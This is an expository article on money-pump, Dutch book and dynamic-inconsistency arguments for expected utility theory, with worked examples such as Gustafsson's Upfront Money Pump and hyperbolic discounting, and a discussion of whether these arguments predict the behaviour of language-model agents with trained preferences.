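# Money-pump, sure-loss and dynamic-inconsistency arguments for AI agents with trained preferences

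## Preferences, prospects and expected utility

A money-pump argument is meant to show that a pattern of preferences is irrational because an agent with those preferences would, in some possible situation, pay for something it could have kept for free. Sure-loss arguments, also known as Dutch book arguments, apply the same kind of reasoning to probabilities, and dynamic-inconsistency arguments apply it to plans that an agent adopts and later drops. Philosophers and economists have used all three to defend expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice under uncertainty. More recently, writers on artificial intelligence have used them to predict how highly capable AI agents will behave. But many of today's AI agents run on language models, whose preferences come from training and are not written down in advance. Whether arguments about an idealised chooser apply to such systems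 depends partly on what the arguments prove, and explaining that requires defining some terms first.

### Preferences and prospects

A preference is a disposition to choose one option over another. An agent that would take tea if offered tea or coffee prefers tea, even if nobody ever makes the offer and whether or not the agent feels anything about tea. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), most philosophers instead think of a preference as a judgment that explains a person's choices and is distinct from the disposition to make them. The dispositional reading suits AI systems because researchers can test for a disposition without first settling what, if anything, the system thinks or feels.

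*Outlines of a Formal Theory of Value, I* (Davidson, McKinsey and Suppes, 1955) concludes that it is generally more plausible to treat preferences as dispositions that last over a period, with particular choices as evidence for them, than to treat each choice as a preference. The reason it gives is that if each choice were a preference, nobody could ever establish how a person ranks more than two things. Suppose someone picks *a* over *b* on Monday, *b* over *c* on Tuesday and *c* over *a* on Wednesday. One could always reply that the chooser had an orderly ranking every day and changed it overnight. Similarly, a language model may answer one question differently on two occasions because the software usually picks each word partly at random, so a single answer is weak evidence of what the model is disposed to choose.

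Most options have uncertain results, which expected utility theory describes using prospects. *Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson 2022), a book-length defence of the theory, defines a final outcome as a description of the world that captures everything the agent cares about. It defines a prospect as a probability distribution over final outcomes. A lottery ticket is a prospect, and so is a sure thing, which has only one possible outcome.

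A utility function *u* attaches a number to each outcome, higher for outcomes the agent prefers. The expected utility of a prospect is the sum of those numbers, each weighted by the probability of its outcome:

EU(X) = Σ p(o) · u(o), summed over every outcome o that X might produce.

Expected utility theory is the claim that an agent should find X at least as preferable as Y exactly when EU(X) is at least as large as EU(Y).

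An agent that maximises expected utility can turn down a gamble that pays more on average than the alternative, because utility need not rise in proportion to money. Suppose that an agent's utility for a sum of money is the square root of the number of dollars, and that it can choose between a sure $40 and a coin toss that pays $100 on heads and nothing on tails. The toss pays $50 on average, but its expected utility is ½ × 10 + ½ × 0 = 5. The sure $40 has a utility of about 6.3, so the agent takes it. It would take any sure sum above $25, since $25 has a utility of 5.

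### Measuring utility

The square root was stipulated, but a real agent's utilities have to be found, and a ranking of outcomes alone does not give enough information to find them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example in which one gamble has even chances of outcomes with utilities 2 and 4, and another has even chances of outcomes with utilities 0 and 5. The averages are 3 and 2.5, so the first gamble looks better. If the 5 is changed to a 10, the ranking of the four outcomes stays the same, but the second gamble's average rises to 5 and it looks better than the first.

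Frank Ramsey, and later John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, saw that gambles can be used to measure utility. Suppose a traveller prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam. The traveller is offered either Bangkok for certain or a lottery between Cardiff and Amsterdam, and the odds are adjusted until the two options seem equally good. If that happens when the chance of Cardiff is 3/4, then Bangkok has a utility of 3/4 on a scale where Amsterdam is 0 and Cardiff is 1. The end points are arbitrary. If Amsterdam were 1 and Cardiff 5, Bangkok would be 4. Such scales differ only in zero point and unit, as Celsius and Fahrenheit do. The numbers alone therefore cannot show whether one traveller wants Cardiff more than another does.

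### The four axioms

The measurement works only if the traveller already evaluates lotteries by their expected utility. In 1944, von Neumann and Morgenstern removed that assumption by giving four conditions on preferences, or axioms, that guarantee it. In the notation used here, A ≻ B means that the agent prefers A to B, A ~ B means that the agent is indifferent between them, and A ≽ B means that either of these holds. The prospect pA + (1−p)B yields A with probability p and B otherwise.

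- *Completeness*: for any A and B, either A ≽ B or B ≽ A (or both). Between a job in Leeds and a job in Lyon, the agent prefers one or is exactly indifferent.
- *Transitivity*: if A ≽ B and B ≽ C, then A ≽ C. An agent that prefers tea to coffee and coffee to water prefers tea to water.
- *Continuity*: if A ≻ B ≻ C, there are probabilities p and q, both strictly between 0 and 1, such that pA + (1−p)C ≻ B ≻ qA + (1−q)C. An agent with $10 in hand would stake it for a prize of $20 if the chance of winning were high enough, and would keep it if the chance were low enough.
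- *Independence*: if A ≻ B, then pA + (1−p)C ≻ pB + (1−p)C for any C and any p strictly between 0 and 1. An agent that prefers tea to coffee also prefers a coin toss between tea and water to a coin toss between coffee and water.

Completeness may be the most questionable of these axioms, although it looks the most innocent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that if preferences are only dispositions to choose, Completeness seems to hold automatically, because an agent that faces two options has to end up with one of them. But an agent can pick an option without preferring it or being indifferent. An agent that is indifferent between two jobs will take whichever one comes with an extra dollar. An agent with a *preferential gap* between the jobs has no preference between them and still has none when one comes with an extra dollar, which violates Completeness. This difference shows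 up in choices once someone offers the dollar, so preferences can be incomplete even if they are only dispositions to choose. Many philosophers think such gaps are not irrational, because they hold that rationality constrains the comparisons an agent makes but does not require it to make every comparison.

A more visceral objection to continuity is that no probability of winning $10 could make it worth risking death. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that most people would cross a street to pick up a $10 bill they had dropped, even though crossing carries a very small chance of being killed.

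### What a representation theorem proves

Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that an agent's preferences over prospects satisfy the four axioms if and only if the agent ranks prospects by their expected utility under some utility function. That function is unique apart from the choice of zero and unit. Results of this type are called representation theorems because they show that numbers can represent a pattern of preferences.

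The proof uses the traveller's scale again. It assigns the best outcome a utility of 1 and the worst a utility of 0. For any outcome in between, the axioms guarantee a probability p at which the agent is indifferent between that outcome and a gamble that yields the best outcome with probability p and the worst otherwise. That p is the outcome's utility. By independence, replacing each outcome in a prospect with its matching gamble doesn't change the agent's ranking. These replacements turn every prospect into a gamble between the best outcome and the worst, in which the chance of the best outcome equals the original prospect's expected utility. An agent that satisfies the axioms prefers a higher chance of the best outcome, so it ranks prospects by expected utility.

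The converse of the theorem also holds, so preferences that violate even one axiom have no expected-utility representation. For example, if an agent prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, the utility of A would have to be greater than itself.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern took the probabilities as given. In 1954, Leonard Savage used a longer list of axioms to prove a theorem that derives both the agent's probabilities and its utilities from its preferences. For example, someone who would rather win a prize if a coin lands heads than win the same prize if it lands tails presumably thinks heads more likely.

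None of this establishes that anybody *must* satisfy the axioms. The theorem is a conditional, with no premise about rationality or losing money. An agent that satisfies the axioms acts *as if* it were maximising something, but it need not contain a utility function or do any calculating. Christopher Meacham and Jonathan Weisberg go further in a 2011 article (abstract on PhilArchive), arguing that representation theorems can neither characterise an agent's degrees of belief and utilities nor justify the rule that one should maximise expected utility. Showing that agents should satisfy the axioms takes a separate argument, and money pumps are one way to make it.

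### Money pumps, Dutch books and broken plans

A money pump is a sequence of offers, known to the agent in advance, in which its preferences lead it to pay for something it could have kept for free. A Dutch book is a set of bets that are each acceptable at the agent's stated probabilities but together lose it money whatever happens. In the simplest example, from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments*, an agent is 51% confident of a claim and 51% confident of its negation, so it pays $1.02 for a pair of bets that returns exactly $1. An agent is dynamically inconsistent if it prefers a plan at the start but later prefers to depart from it, at a point the plan covered and without having learned anything unexpected. For example, a diner resolves to skip dessert, then orders it when the waiter arrives on schedule.

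The argument about bets is the oldest in print. In *Truth and probability*, written in 1926 and published after his death, Ramsey (1931) argued that the odds a person will accept on bets measure their degrees of belief, and he proposed axioms for choice that imply the laws of probability. He remarked only in passing that a Dutch book could be made against someone who broke those laws, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports considerable debate over what he meant to show by this. Bruno de Finetti made the point central. In 1937 he called degrees of belief *coherent* if no Dutch book can be made against them, and these are the ones that obey the laws of probability.

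Davidson and colleagues introduced the counterpart for preferences in 1955. Their example is a Mr. S., who ranks three university posts in a circle and pays a department head to move him from one to the next. They credited it to Norman Dalkey of the RAND Corporation. Gustafsson traces the term "money pump" to Ward Edwards, Harold Lindman and Lawrence Phillips in 1965.

### Two claims

Someone who accepts a money-pump argument might draw the normative conclusion that violating the axiom it defends is irrational, or the predictive conclusion that capable AI agents will not violate it. Discussions of AI often move from the first to the second without showing that capable agents will be rational in this sense.

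Gustafsson's book defends the normative claim. He holds that there are compelling money-pump arguments for Completeness, Transitivity and Independence, but concedes that he has only something close to one for Continuity. His case for Transitivity assumes Completeness, his case for Independence assumes both, and his case for Continuity assumes all the rest, so rejecting his argument for Completeness also undermines his arguments for the other three. The arguments do not depend on how likely anyone is to meet an exploiter, because they treat the possible loss as a sign of a fault in the structure of the preferences.

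Likelihoods matter a great deal for prediction. An irrational pattern could persist in a very capable system because nobody ever exploits it, or because removing it would take more effort than it is worth. A system might also satisfy an axiom that rationality does not require, simply because its training left it that way. Predicting that a pattern will not occur because it is irrational therefore requires a further premise about the process that produces AI agents, for instance that developers or market competition will remove behaviour that leads to losses. Davidson and colleagues distinguished between defining rationality and predicting behaviour. They treated their conditions first as a definition of rational ranking, and only afterwards as a possible predictive tool, for which they claimed success "in certain areas" of economics.

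### How a language model comes by its preferences

The simplest case for the predictive claim is an agent whose designer wrote down its utility function. For example, a warehouse robot's program might list the possible outcomes, assign each a utility, estimate probabilities, and select the action with the highest expected utility. If the program calculates correctly, the robot's preferences satisfy all four axioms by construction, so no money-pump argument is needed to show that they do.

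A language model begins as a network with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, that takes in text and outputs a probability for each word or word fragment that might come next. Developers train it on an enormous body of writing, and after each batch an algorithm adjusts the parameters to make the words that actually came next slightly more probable. The writing comes from millions of people who want incompatible things. At this stage, a model will continue a miser's letter as a miser would and a gambler's letter as a gambler would, so there may be no single answer to what the model itself prefers.

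Next, developers tune the model on human comparisons, in which people read two answers to the same request and mark the better one. In the classic version of the method, a second network learns from these comparisons to give each answer *y* a score *r(y)*, fitted so that the probability of a person preferring *y* to *z* is 1 / (1 + e^−(r(y) − r(z))). Equal scores give a probability of 50%, and a lead of 2 points gives about 88%. Developers then train the language model to produce answers that score highly, usually with a penalty for moving too far from the model as it was before this stage. Other versions omit the second network and train the language model directly on the comparisons.

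Developers also use reinforcement learning on tasks where a computer can check the result, such as mathematics problems with known answers or code that must pass tests. The model makes many attempts, and the algorithm makes the successful ones more probable. For agents, an attempt can be a long sequence of actions.

The scores used in this process look like utilities, and they are complete and transitive because any list of numbers is. But they are used to adjust the model's parameters during training, and the finished model does not ordinarily use them, so they don't show that it maximises utility. Nor do they usually rank outcomes. A person who marks one answer as better than another is judging a piece of text, perhaps for its clarity or tact, and rarely the states of the world that would follow if someone acted on it. The model's dispositions to choose between such states are a by-product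 of training. Nothing in the basic procedure checks that a model which picks A over B and B over C will also pick A over C, or that it will pick the same way when the question is worded differently. Preferences that result from fitting a model to data or reward in this way are *trained preferences*, and researchers have to test whether they satisfy any of the four axioms.

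## Cyclic preferences and the money pump

A trained model has *cyclic* preferences if it prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. The best-known money-pump argument is against such preferences.

A rule that looks sensible can produce a cycle. Suppose a purchasing agent compares laptops on price, weight and battery life, and prefers whichever is better on at least two of the three. Laptop A is the cheapest and the heaviest, with the second-best battery life. B is second on price and the lightest, with the worst battery life. C is the most expensive and second on weight, with the best battery life. A beats B on price and battery life, B beats C on price and weight, and C beats A on weight and battery life. Gustafsson traces such examples to a 1954 paper by the mathematician Kenneth May. He also describes a coffee drinker who cannot taste the difference between one lump of sugar and two, or between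 two and three, and so prefers the smaller amount in each case. But the drinker can taste the difference between one and three, and prefers three.

### The dean's three contracts

Gustafsson's main illustration, adapted from the story of Mr. S., is set in 1955. A new professor holds contract A, a full professorship at $5,000 a year. The professor prefers contract C, an assistant professorship at $6,000, to A because C pays a lot more. But the professor prefers contract B, an associate professorship at $5,500, to C because B carries more prestige for only slightly less money, and prefers A to B for the same reason.

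The dean has heard about the professor's preferences. He charges the professor $20 to swap contract A for C, another $20 to swap C for B, and another $20 to swap B for A. The professor now holds the original contract and has lost $60, and the dean is offering contract C again.

The money pump works only if the professor is willing to pay. Someone who preferred B to C, but not by enough to give up any money, would never hand over the $20. Gustafsson therefore assumes that if an agent strictly prefers X to Y, it also prefers some *souring* of X to Y. A souring of X is a version of X that is certainly worse in one respect the agent cares about and otherwise the same. So if the agent prefers A to B, there is a souring of A, written A−, such that A ≻ A− ≻ B.

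An agent that doesn't care about money does nothing irrational by giving it away, so the exploiter would have to take something the agent does care about, perhaps time or computing power. A harder case is an agent that cares only about whole cents, since even one cent might be too much for it to pay. Gustafsson's fallback is to have such an agent accept a small chance of losing a cent. The exploiter then profits only some of the time, but still risks nothing.

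Philosophers usually analyse a simpler version in which only the last trade costs anything, since one payment is enough to show the loss. The agent starts with A. The exploiter offers C for A, then B for C, then A− (A minus a payment) for B. An agent that accepts every trade ends up with A−, when it could have kept A for free by refusing the first offer.

### Looking ahead

An agent that accepts all three trades is using *myopic choice*, treating each offer as if it were the only choice it would make. *Naive choice* is slightly better, because a naive agent considers all the plans open to it and picks one with a good result. But it starts the plan without asking whether it will carry it through.

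An agent with cyclic preferences can still be money-pumped if it chooses naively. It isn't obvious what such an agent should count as a good result, because each of A, A−, B and C is worse than one of the others. One rule that Gustafsson considers excludes an option only if some rival beats it and also beats everything that it beats. This rule excludes A−, because A beats both A− and B, the only option A− beats. The agent may aim for any of the remaining options. Suppose it aims for B and accepts the first two trades. Once it holds B, it can only keep B or trade it for A−. It prefers A−, so it makes the trade and ends up with the option the rule excluded.

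An agent with *foresight* knows the whole sequence of offers and predicts its own later choices, so it can use backward induction, starting from the last trade. If it held B, it would pay to get A back, so trading C for B would leave it with A−. It prefers C to A−, so it would refuse that trade and keep C. Since it also prefers C to A, it makes the first trade and ends up with C without paying anything.

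Foresight is a serious problem for the standard money pump, because the agent knows the offers in advance and can plan for them. If it didn't know them, a loss might show only that the exploiter had better information.

In 2000, the philosopher Wlodek Rabinowicz published a money pump that works against agents who use backward induction. The exploiter makes three offers in total and repeats any offer the agent refuses. The agent will accept the last offer, whichever it is. When two offers remain, an agent holding C trades because it will end up with A− if it does and B if it doesn't. An agent still holding A also trades, because it will end up with B if it does and C if it doesn't. Accepting the first offer therefore leads to A−, while refusing it leads to B. The agent prefers A− to B, so it accepts all three trades and pays to get back the A it started with.

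However, this calculation requires the agent to trust itself to choose rationally even after it has chosen irrationally. Suppose the agent thinks that accepting the first trade would be a mistake, and that after one mistake it would probably make others and end up with C. It then expects to get C if it accepts and B if it refuses. It prefers B, so accepting is a mistake, as it thought. The only way to rule out this self-supporting expectation is to insist that an agent must keep trusting its own judgement after a lapse, which is implausible, since irrational choices might become a habit.

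### The Upfront Money Pump

Gustafsson and Rabinowicz (2020), in *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*, solve this problem by reversing the order of the offers. The agent again starts with A, but now accepting any offer ends the sequence:

1. The exploiter asks for a small payment, after which the agent keeps A and the exploiter leaves. Accepting gives A−.
2. If the agent refuses, the exploiter offers B for A.
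3. If the agent refuses again, the exploiter offers C for A. An agent that refuses this too keeps A for free.

At the last offer, the agent would take C, because it prefers C to A. The second offer is therefore a choice between B now and C later, and the agent would take B. The first offer is then a choice between A− and B. The agent prefers A−, so it pays. In the dean's office, the professor would pay $20 to keep a full professorship, because refusing would lead to an associate professorship.

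In this pump, every choice that is rational by backward induction ends the sequence of decisions. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz therefore need to assume only that an agent stays rational, and trusts itself to stay rational, at points it can reach without having made an irrational choice.

Their proof is by contradiction. Suppose it is rational to refuse both the first offer and the second. The agent could then reach the last offer without a mistake, so it would still be rational there and would take C. It would know this at the second offer, and since it prefers B to C, refusing B would be irrational, which contradicts the supposition. So if refusing the first offer is rational, the agent will take B at the second. But it would know this at the first offer, and it prefers A− to B, so refusing the first offer is irrational.

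One objection is that paying may also be irrational, which would leave the agent with no rational choice. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz reply that we can still suppose that paying is rational. An agent that expects to take B if it refuses has a good reason to take A− instead.

The same method works on longer cycles, and the exploiter can use it to take much more than $20. If the agent always prefers the better-ranked of two neighbouring options in the cycle as long as it costs no more than a cent extra, the exploiter can prepare a series of about a hundred million offers. The last is C for one cent, the one before it is B for two cents, the one before that is A for three cents, and so on back to the opening offer of A for $1,000,000.02. By the same reasoning, the agent accepts the opening offer, and the exploiter never has to make the others.

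### What the agent knows and controls

The argument concerns a possible case in which the agent sees the complete list of offers in advance, so it doesn't matter that real agents rarely do. The condition does limit what counts as evidence. If a researcher reveals trades one at a time and an AI system loses points, the loss may be due to surprise rather than cyclic preferences.

Another objection is that an agent facing the Upfront Money Pump cannot really keep A for free, because at the start it has no way of making its later self turn down B and C. Paying is then the best it can do. Gustafsson agrees that the payment is sensible *given* the preferences. What he objects to is the preferences, since the cycle is the reason the agent can't count on itself to keep A. (An agent that could adopt a plan and stick to it against its later preferences would escape, which is the idea behind resolute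 choice.)

The philosopher Arif Ahmed suggested in 2017 that agents with cyclic preferences could protect themselves by self-regulation. A self-regulating agent avoids, where it can, any option that might lead to a result it would have rejected in a direct choice among all the available results. The agent would reject A− in a direct choice among A, A−, B and C, so it refuses to pay at the start and later takes B.

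Gustafsson answers that the proof by contradiction applies to this agent too, so its refusal is irrational given its preferences. Ahmed responds that the agent keeps its money whether or not its refusal is irrational. Gustafsson considers this irrelevant to his question, which is whether cyclic preferences are irrational. But it matters for predicting how AI systems behave, because a simple protective rule might let a capable agent keep its cyclic preferences and lose nothing in the Upfront Money Pump.

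But Gustafsson also builds a pump that works on agents that self-regulate. The agent holds a lottery ticket with equal chances of A, B and C. The exploiter offers to exchange it for a ticket with equal chances of A−, B− and C−. If the agent refuses, the draw takes place and the exploiter then offers C−− if the agent has won A, A−− if it has won B, or B−− if it has won C. (Two minus signs mark an option soured twice.) Because of the cycle, the agent would accept any of these trades. Refusing the exchange therefore gives it equal chances of A−−, B−− and C−−, which is worse than the equal chances of A−, B− and C− it gets by accepting. In a direct choice, it would reject both in favour of the original ticket, so self-regulation cannot steer it away from either. The agent therefore accepts the exchange and ends up with a worse version of a ticket it could have kept by refusing every offer.

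### Describing the outcomes more finely

An agent might also avoid exploitation if it cares how it reached an outcome. It prefers A− to B, but it might also prefer B to "A− when I could have kept A". It would then refuse to pay at the start of the Upfront Money Pump. Describing outcomes this way removes the cycle, because the exploiter is offering "A− when I could have kept A", which is a different outcome from the A− that the agent prefers to B.

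Sometimes it is clearly right to describe outcomes more finely. In an example Gustafsson takes from the philosopher John Broome, someone prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, visiting Rome to mountaineering, and mountaineering to staying at home. This person may feel that staying at home is cowardly only when the alternative is mountaineering. "Staying at home" then covers two different outcomes, and the preferences contain no cycle, though they appear to.

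If any difference could separate two outcomes, however, no choices would ever reveal a cycle, and any behaviour would count as maximising some utility function. Gustafsson therefore treats two outcomes as the same exactly when rationality requires indifference between them. A traveller may reasonably care about being a coward, so staying at home as a coward and staying at home without being one are different outcomes. It would not be reasonable to care, for its own sake, about which alternatives were available. If the traveller also prefers mountaineering to staying at home *without* being a coward, the cycle is real and an exploiter can build a money pump from it.

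Gustafsson thinks this limit rules out "when I could have kept A". Once the agent has lost the chance to keep A for free, he argues, that chance is a sunk cost, and a rational agent ignores sunk costs. At the start of the Upfront Money Pump, the agent still has the chance. But it can predict that it won't keep A if it refuses to pay, so he thinks it should already treat A as lost.

This last step is the most open to doubt, since the agent can still refuse every offer. The limit also relies on a judgement about what it is reasonable to care about, and Gustafsson acknowledges that this departs from a purely formal theory of choice. *On Money-Pump Arguments*, a critique of his book, describes an agent that keeps paying to move from city to city and back again. The agent is wasting its money if it wants to be in a particular city, but not if it wants to travel. The critique adds that an exploiter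 who also controls how the agent interprets the offers can trivially exploit the agent.

We can usually guess which description of a person's choices is right. A trained model's preferences may depend on different distinctions from ours, so a circle of choices alone doesn't show that its preferences are cyclic. We would need separate evidence about which differences the model responds to, such as whether it would choose a future full of paid round trips over one in which it stays put and keeps the money.

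### Endless series of offers

The money-pump argument would prove too much if it also implied that agents with clearly reasonable preferences are irrational. Some cases with infinitely many trades seem to show that it does. Suppose an agent prefers more money to less. An exploiter offers to improve A to A+, then A+ to A++, and so on forever, adding money each time. Each trade looks like an improvement, and the agent can stop whenever it likes and keep its winnings. But if it accepts every offer, it has to return everything and pay extra, which leaves it with A−, less than it started with.

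Barrett and Arntzenius, in *An Infinite Decision Puzzle*, describe an agent that takes the largest available profit on each of infinitely many transactions and ends up worse off than one that always takes the smallest. *Satan, Saint Peter and Saint Petersburg* concludes that agents whose preferences have no obvious defect can still be money-pumped. Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne (2003), in *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding*, claim to show that Dutch book arguments have no force in infinite cases.

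Gustafsson tries to show that expected-utility maximisers avoid the money pump if they use foresight. Suppose the agent were rationally required to accept every offer. At the first offer, it would foresee ending up with A− if it accepted and A if it refused, so it would refuse. It therefore cannot be rationally required to accept every offer. To show that accepting every offer isn't rationally permitted either, Gustafsson adds a precautionary rule: an agent must not choose an option that could rationally lead to an outcome worse than every outcome the alternative could rationally lead to. If accepting every offer were permitted, accepting the first could lead to A−, while refusing it guarantees A, so the rule forbids accepting it.

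This doesn't settle what the agent should do. Stopping at the first opportunity can't be a general rule, because the exploiter could start by offering to go away for a small fee, and an agent that stopped there would pay to keep A. Gustafsson suggests, in what he calls a sketch, that the agent should refuse to pay the fee and walk away with A. Any reason for continuing would support either continuing forever or stopping after some arbitrary number of trades, and the agent would have no particular reason to stop when it reached that number.

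An agent that ends up with A gives up money it could certainly have had. Gustafsson accepts this but distinguishes missing a sure gain from paying for something one could have kept. He treats only the payment as a sign of irrationality, since otherwise simply wanting more money would count as irrational.

Even if his sketch fails, the case against cyclic preferences seems only slightly weaker. The problem arises only because the series has no last offer. With a million offers, the agent would accept all but the last and keep its winnings. Cyclic preferences lead to a loss with just three offers, and any real agent will receive only finitely many.

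### Irrational without an exploiter

An agent with cyclic preferences would pay in the Upfront Money Pump. To conclude that its preferences are irrational, Gustafsson needs two further principles. The first is that it is irrational to knowingly pay for something one could have kept for free. The second is that preferences that would force an agent to act irrationally in some possible situation are irrational in every situation. He defends the second principle by arguing that there is no "rational luck", meaning that whether an agent is rational should not depend on the circumstances it happens to be in.

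If these principles are right, even a tiny loss is enough for the argument. The argument is about whether cyclic preferences are rational, so Derek Parfit's point that they might also have good effects doesn't answer it. But someone who rejects the second principle could accept every step of the Upfront Money Pump and still deny that a cycle is irrational in an agent that will never face a money pump. In their joint paper, Gustafsson and Rabinowicz decline to discuss whether being exploitable shows that an agent is irrational. The argument also requires the pump to be possible, so it doesn't cover cycles among outcomes that no sequence of offers could present in the right order.

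Its conclusion is also weaker than the Transitivity axiom. An agent that prefers A to B and B to C, but is indifferent between A and C, violates Transitivity without having cyclic preferences, so Gustafsson needs a further argument to rule out such preferences. The purchasing agent that judges laptops on two counts out of three does have cyclic preferences, so if Gustafsson's principles hold, it is irrational even before anyone offers it a trade.

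## Dynamic inconsistency and sticking to a plan

The purchasing agent's preferences form a cycle, but they don't change from one offer to the next. Gustafsson holds the agent's preferences constant in all his money pumps. An agent whose preferences are orderly at every moment can also end up worse off if its ranking at one moment conflicts with its ranking at another.

Such an agent is dynamically inconsistent, provided that its plan covered the later moment and it has learned nothing unexpected since making the plan. A plan is a list of choices, one for each situation the agent might reach. *Dynamic inconsistency*, a wiki entry on the rationality website LessWrong, gives the example of someone who decides on Tuesday that if they buy whisky in Wednesday's sale, they shouldn't drink it before the weekend, however tempted they are. On Wednesday they buy the whisky, feel tempted and drink it.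 The temptation doesn't count as unexpected, because their plan allowed for it. Someone who doesn't want to swim on Tuesday but goes swimming on Wednesday is not inconsistent, because Tuesday's preference was only about Tuesday.

### Surprises, new tastes and money pumps

A hiker who plans to cross a bridge but turns back after finding that a flood has destroyed it isn't being dynamically inconsistent, because the hiker has learned something unexpected. If the hiker had planned to turn back in case of a flood, turning back would follow the plan.

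Changes of taste are less clear-cut. Suppose a child plans to spend her first wages on sweets, but at eighteen would rather buy clothes. If it never occurred to her that her tastes might change, her plan didn't cover the situation she is now in. If she foresaw the change and wanted her older self to buy sweets anyway, she fits the definition. She could have avoided the conflict by planning to buy whatever she liked best when she was paid. Some changes are brief and predictable. *Temptation and Preference-Based Instrumental Rationality* (2017) describes a viewer who plans to watch one episode of a show during a coffee break but, after watching it, prefers to watch another.

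Being dynamically inconsistent is also different from being money-pumped. The diner who orders dessert after all abandons his plan, but he hasn't paid for something he could have kept for free. An agent with cyclic preferences that uses foresight in the Upfront Money Pump does pay for something it could have kept for free, but it follows its plan, which was to pay at the first offer.

### Discounting and reversed preferences

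Many agents *discount* future rewards, meaning they value a reward less the longer they have to wait for it. Suppose an agent values a reward of x that arrives in t days at x/(1+t), which is a form of *hyperbolic discounting*. It can have either a reward of 60 on day 10 or a reward of 100 on day 11.

| | Value of 60 on day 10 | Value of 100 on day 11 |
|---|---|---|
| On day 0 | 5.45 | 8.33 |
| On day 9 | 30 | 33.33 |
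| On day 10 | 60 | 50 |

On day 0 the agent prefers to wait for the 100, and it still does on day 9, but on day 10 it prefers the 60. It uses the same formula throughout and has learned only that ten days have passed. Waiting an extra day for the 100 makes little difference to its value when the 60 is also ten days away, but halves it when the 60 is available immediately.

People often behave like this. *Time Consistent Discounting* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) reports that many people prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, but 30 days later prefer $100 immediately to $110 the next day. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007), experiments suggest that other animals' preferences reverse similarly.

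An exploiter can profit by charging the agent to switch vouchers and then charging it again to switch back. Suppose the agent starts with a voucher for 60 on day 10. On day 0, the exploiter offers to exchange it for a voucher for 100 on day 11, for a fee of 2. The exchange is worth 8.33 − 5.45 = 2.88 to the agent, so it accepts. On day 10, the exploiter offers to reverse the exchange for a fee of 9. Reversing it is now worth 60 − 50 = 10 to the agent, so it accepts again. The agent has paid 11 in total and has the same voucher it started with.

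*Exponential discounting* prevents these reversals. It multiplies the value of a reward by the same factor, γ, for each day of waiting, so a reward of x in t days is worth x·γ^t. If γ is 0.9, the 100 is worth 31.4 on day 0 and the 60 is worth 20.9. On day 10, they are worth 90 and 60. The 100 is worth 1.5 times as much as the 60 on both days. An exponential discounter can still be very impatient. If γ is 0.5, it prefers the 60 on both days.

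### Which artificial agents discount consistently?

Lattimore and Hutter consider an artificial agent that acts in a series of steps and receives a reward at each one. Let d(k, t) be the weight the agent gives, at step k, to a reward that arrives at step t. At every step, the agent looks for the *policy*, a rule that selects an action for each possible history, with the highest expected sum of weighted rewards. Its weights are time-consistent if, in every environment, the policies that are best by the weights of different steps agree about all the choices still to come. Lattimore and Hutter prove that this is true exactly when, for each step k, there is a number α_k such that

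d(k, t) = α_k · d(1, t) for every t from k onwards.

The agent can scale its remaining weights up or down, but the ratio between any two of them has to stay the same.

The hyperbolic discounter violates this condition. On day 0, its weight for day 10 is about 1.09 times its weight for day 11, but on day 10 it is twice as large. The ratio of the rewards, 100 to 60, is about 1.67. This lies between the two weight ratios, so the agent's preference reverses. The proof uses the same idea, since whenever a weight ratio changes, some pair of rewards will make the agent change its mind.

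If the weights depend only on how long the agent has to wait, exponential discounting is the only rule that satisfies the condition. The economist Robert Strotz showed this in 1955. Other rules satisfy it if the weights can depend on the date. For example, an agent that counts all rewards equally up to step 1,000 and ignores any after that is consistent. But an agent that always counts only the next 1,000 steps is not, because its horizon keeps moving.

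An agent whose planning horizon moves forward with time can put off a reward forever. Lattimore and Hutter describe an agent that cares only about the current step and the next one. At each step, it can either collect a reward or wait. The reward is 1/2 at the first step, 2/3 at the second, 3/4 at the third, and so on. At the first step the agent waits, intending to collect 2/3 at the second. But at the second step the 3/4 is within its horizon, so it waits again. It does the same at every later step and never collects anything.

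This environment is designed to expose the agent's inconsistency. Many game-playing programs also have a moving horizon, because they search a fixed number of moves ahead. Lattimore and Hutter say that serious inconsistency nevertheless seems rare in practice, presumably because most games don't reward delay in this way. They also prove that an agent whose weights are almost consistent loses little by its original standard, so rounding errors in exponential discounting, for instance, do no serious harm.

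### Foresight and binding

An agent that knows its preferences will change can do better than making plans and then dropping them. In another of Lattimore and Hutter's examples, the agent can take a reward of 4 at the first step and finish. If it doesn't, it receives 1 and then chooses between getting 3 at the second step and getting 1 at the second step followed by 3 at the third.

At the first step, the agent's weights for the three steps are 2, 1 and 2. Taking the 4 is therefore worth 8, continuing and then taking the immediate 3 is worth 5, and continuing and then waiting for the later 3 is worth 9. But at the second step, the agent's weights for the second and third steps will be 3 and 1, so it will value the immediate 3 at 9 and waiting at 6.

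A naive agent aims for the plan worth 9, changes its mind at the second step and gets 5. An agent with foresight predicts the change of mind and takes the 4, which is worth 8. A resolute agent aims for the plan worth 9 and sticks to it. These values all use the first step's weights. By the second step's weights, the resolute agent gets 6 when it could have had 9, so its advantage depends on which weights are the right standard.

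Strotz was among the first to ask what an agent should do if it knows that it is inconsistent. *Time-consistent stopping under decreasing impatience* (2015) calls the approach based on foresight "consistent planning", in which the agent looks for a strategy that none of its future selves would want to abandon. Its example is a smoker who can quit with some discomfort before a certain date or never quit and die painfully. The best time to quit changes as the smoker reconsiders, so a naive smoker might keep setting new dates, while one with foresight looks for a date that will still seem right when it arrives.

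There may be more than one such strategy. The agent that looks only one step beyond the present could plan to collect its reward at any odd-numbered step, which gives it 1/2, or at any even-numbered step, which gives it 2/3. It would have no reason to deviate later from either plan. Lattimore and Hutter regard this as another reason to use consistent discounting.

Agents can also bind themselves in advance. Odysseus wanted to hear the Sirens sing without following them to his death, so he had his crew tie him to the mast. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an everyday example, in which a worker who keeps spending her retirement savings signs up for automatic deposits that she can't withdraw without a penalty.

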